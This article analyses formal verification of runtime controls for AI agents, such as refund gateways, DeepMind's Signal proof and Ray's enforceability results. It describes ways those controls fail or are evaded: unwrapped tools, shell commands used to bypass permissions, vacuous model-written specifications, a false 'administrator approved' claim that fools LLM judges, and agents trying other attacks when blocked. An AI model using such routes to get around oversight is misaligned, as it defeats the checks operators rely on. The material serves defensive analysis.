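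The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and another 5.3 million to connect it to the instructions. DeepMind's summary gives a lower total, "over three million". The team also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the agents proved that both faulty versions were insecure. A proof of insecurity is stronger evidence than a failed proof of security, which could just mean that the agents stopped too early.

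The proof covers a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). It also assumes that the low-level cryptography works, as ProVerif does. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that people have to trust about 26,000 lines that specify the properties and describe the machine. That is a lot to review, but only about 0.4 percent of the proof's length.

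| Verified system | What the proof covers | What links it to the running program |
|---|---|---|
| SoundGate | A model of the control | Conformance tests, plus Loom's tests of the code |
| Two Raft libraries | Models of their designs | Test runs that fit the models |
| PocketFlow | A program in Dafny | Dafny's translation to Python |
| SymCrypt | A Lean model extracted from the Rust code | Aeneas and the Rust compiler |
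| Signal | Compiled instructions | A description of the processor |

The treatment Signal got would not be enough for a refund gateway because, as Antithesis points out, DeepMind's method models code with a single thread. A gateway handles many requests at once, and several of the errors in the refund examples arise only when two events overlap. For now, a reasonable approach would be to prove the small decision function in code and use TLA+ for the overlapping requests, with tests connecting the two.

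### Actions that never reach the control

SoundGate's guarantee applies only if every tool waits for a release, which is the complete mediation that Anderson required in 1972. Khan implements this in Python with a 22-line wrapper around each tool's action. If a developer forgets to wrap the refund tool, the refund goes out unchecked, even though all the proofs about SoundGate still hold.

The operating system can reduce this risk. Khan used two Linux mechanisms that stop a tool's process from connecting to anything except SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with a network error the first time it runs, which is much easier to notice than a silent payment. These two mechanisms don't stop a tool from writing a file that another program acts on, but a third blocked file writes and two other local channels in Khan's test. All three rely on the Linux kernel, which the proofs don't cover.

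The wrapper also has to identify actions correctly. If it creates a new random key whenever it retries a refund, SoundGate treats each retry as a new action and can pay the customer twice. This breaks no rule, because SoundGate releases each key only once. Using the order number as the key prevents this, but SoundGate would then refuse a legitimate second refund on the same order in the same run.

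PocketFlow's guarantee depends heavily on how narrow the permitted actions are. Moon and Varshney warn that if a general action such as "run a shell command" is permitted, the guarantee limits the agent only to whatever that command can do. A proof that the agent calls only approved tools would still succeed, even though the agent could send the refund through the shell. Tether tries to examine what such commands do, but its proofs start from its own translation of what they did.

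### Proving the wrong property

Moon and Varshney had language models write PocketFlow's specifications as well as its proofs. Because a model that can see the code might write a property that only describes what the code already does, they hid the code from the step that wrote the property. Three automatic checks tested whether the specification was valid Dafny, whether the proof failed without its main invariant, and whether it failed after a language model planted an error.

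For comparison, the language model was also shown the code. In one case, the template for the property had no field for what the program did, and the model left the nearest field empty. A rule about every entry in an empty list is automatically true, just as "every recorded refund has an approval" is true of a system that never records its refunds. The specification therefore passed all three checks without protecting anything.

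The Signal team also found specifications harder than proofs. Tom's Hardware quotes their paper: "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Human experts reviewed every specification. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, told Wired that AI shouldn't write both the goals and the proofs, because it would be taking an exam it had set itself (reported in Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*).

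One practical test for a runtime control is to write down a few refunds that should fail and a few that should succeed, then check that the formal property rejects the first group and allows the second. Someone who knows the business can do this without reading Lean or TLA+. The test would catch an empty list, though not every mistake.

### What no runtime control can guarantee

A runtime control can't enforce some properties even if its code is perfect and every action passes through it. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a control can enforce only safety properties if it must decide before each action, can't undo an action and must never interfere with a run that obeys the policy.

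The paper's example is the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the agent proposes a payment, the control can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, but blocking it may stop an agent that would have confirmed. The control could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, much as Cordon holds outgoing messages, but this works only if the agent can confirm without the payment's result.

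Liveness therefore depends partly on outside responses, such as a reply from a payment service or a manager. Khan does not guarantee that a waiting action ever gets a decision. A company can add a timer that rejects the action after a deadline, and this needs no new safety proof because the TLA+ model already allows a rejection at any moment.

Even a safety property is enforceable only if the control can tell when an action would break it. A control can easily check the amount of a refund, but a rule such as "Never email personal information to an outsider" requires a judgment about text. A proof can show only that the control follows that judgment. Ray tested language models as judges on 132 short instructions. When calibrated to miss at most 10 percent of violations, one model missed about 1 percent but blocked 78 percent of the harmless instructions. Some of that overblocking probably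 reflects the small sample, which contained only 35 violations. In another test, Ray added text claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. The share of violations missed then rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges.

Ray also shows that some policies are impossible to analyze in general before deployment. If a policy language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, its rules can imitate any computer program. No algorithm can then always determine whether a rule will ever block anything, because that is as hard as determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The control can still apply the rule to each action.

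Spending limits and revocation avoid this problem if the counters only go up. Once a total has passed its limit, the exact amount no longer matters, so the analysis has a finite number of cases. If a limit applies separately to each customer, analyzing one customer is enough.

An agent may try something else when a control blocks it. In Ray's tests on 389 tasks, with and without one of the controls, 34 attacks succeeded only without the control and five succeeded only with it. Replaying old logs through a control, as in Tether's main test, can't show how the agent would react to being blocked. A proof that covers every action the agent could propose still holds when the agent changes its behavior, but only for the property it states.
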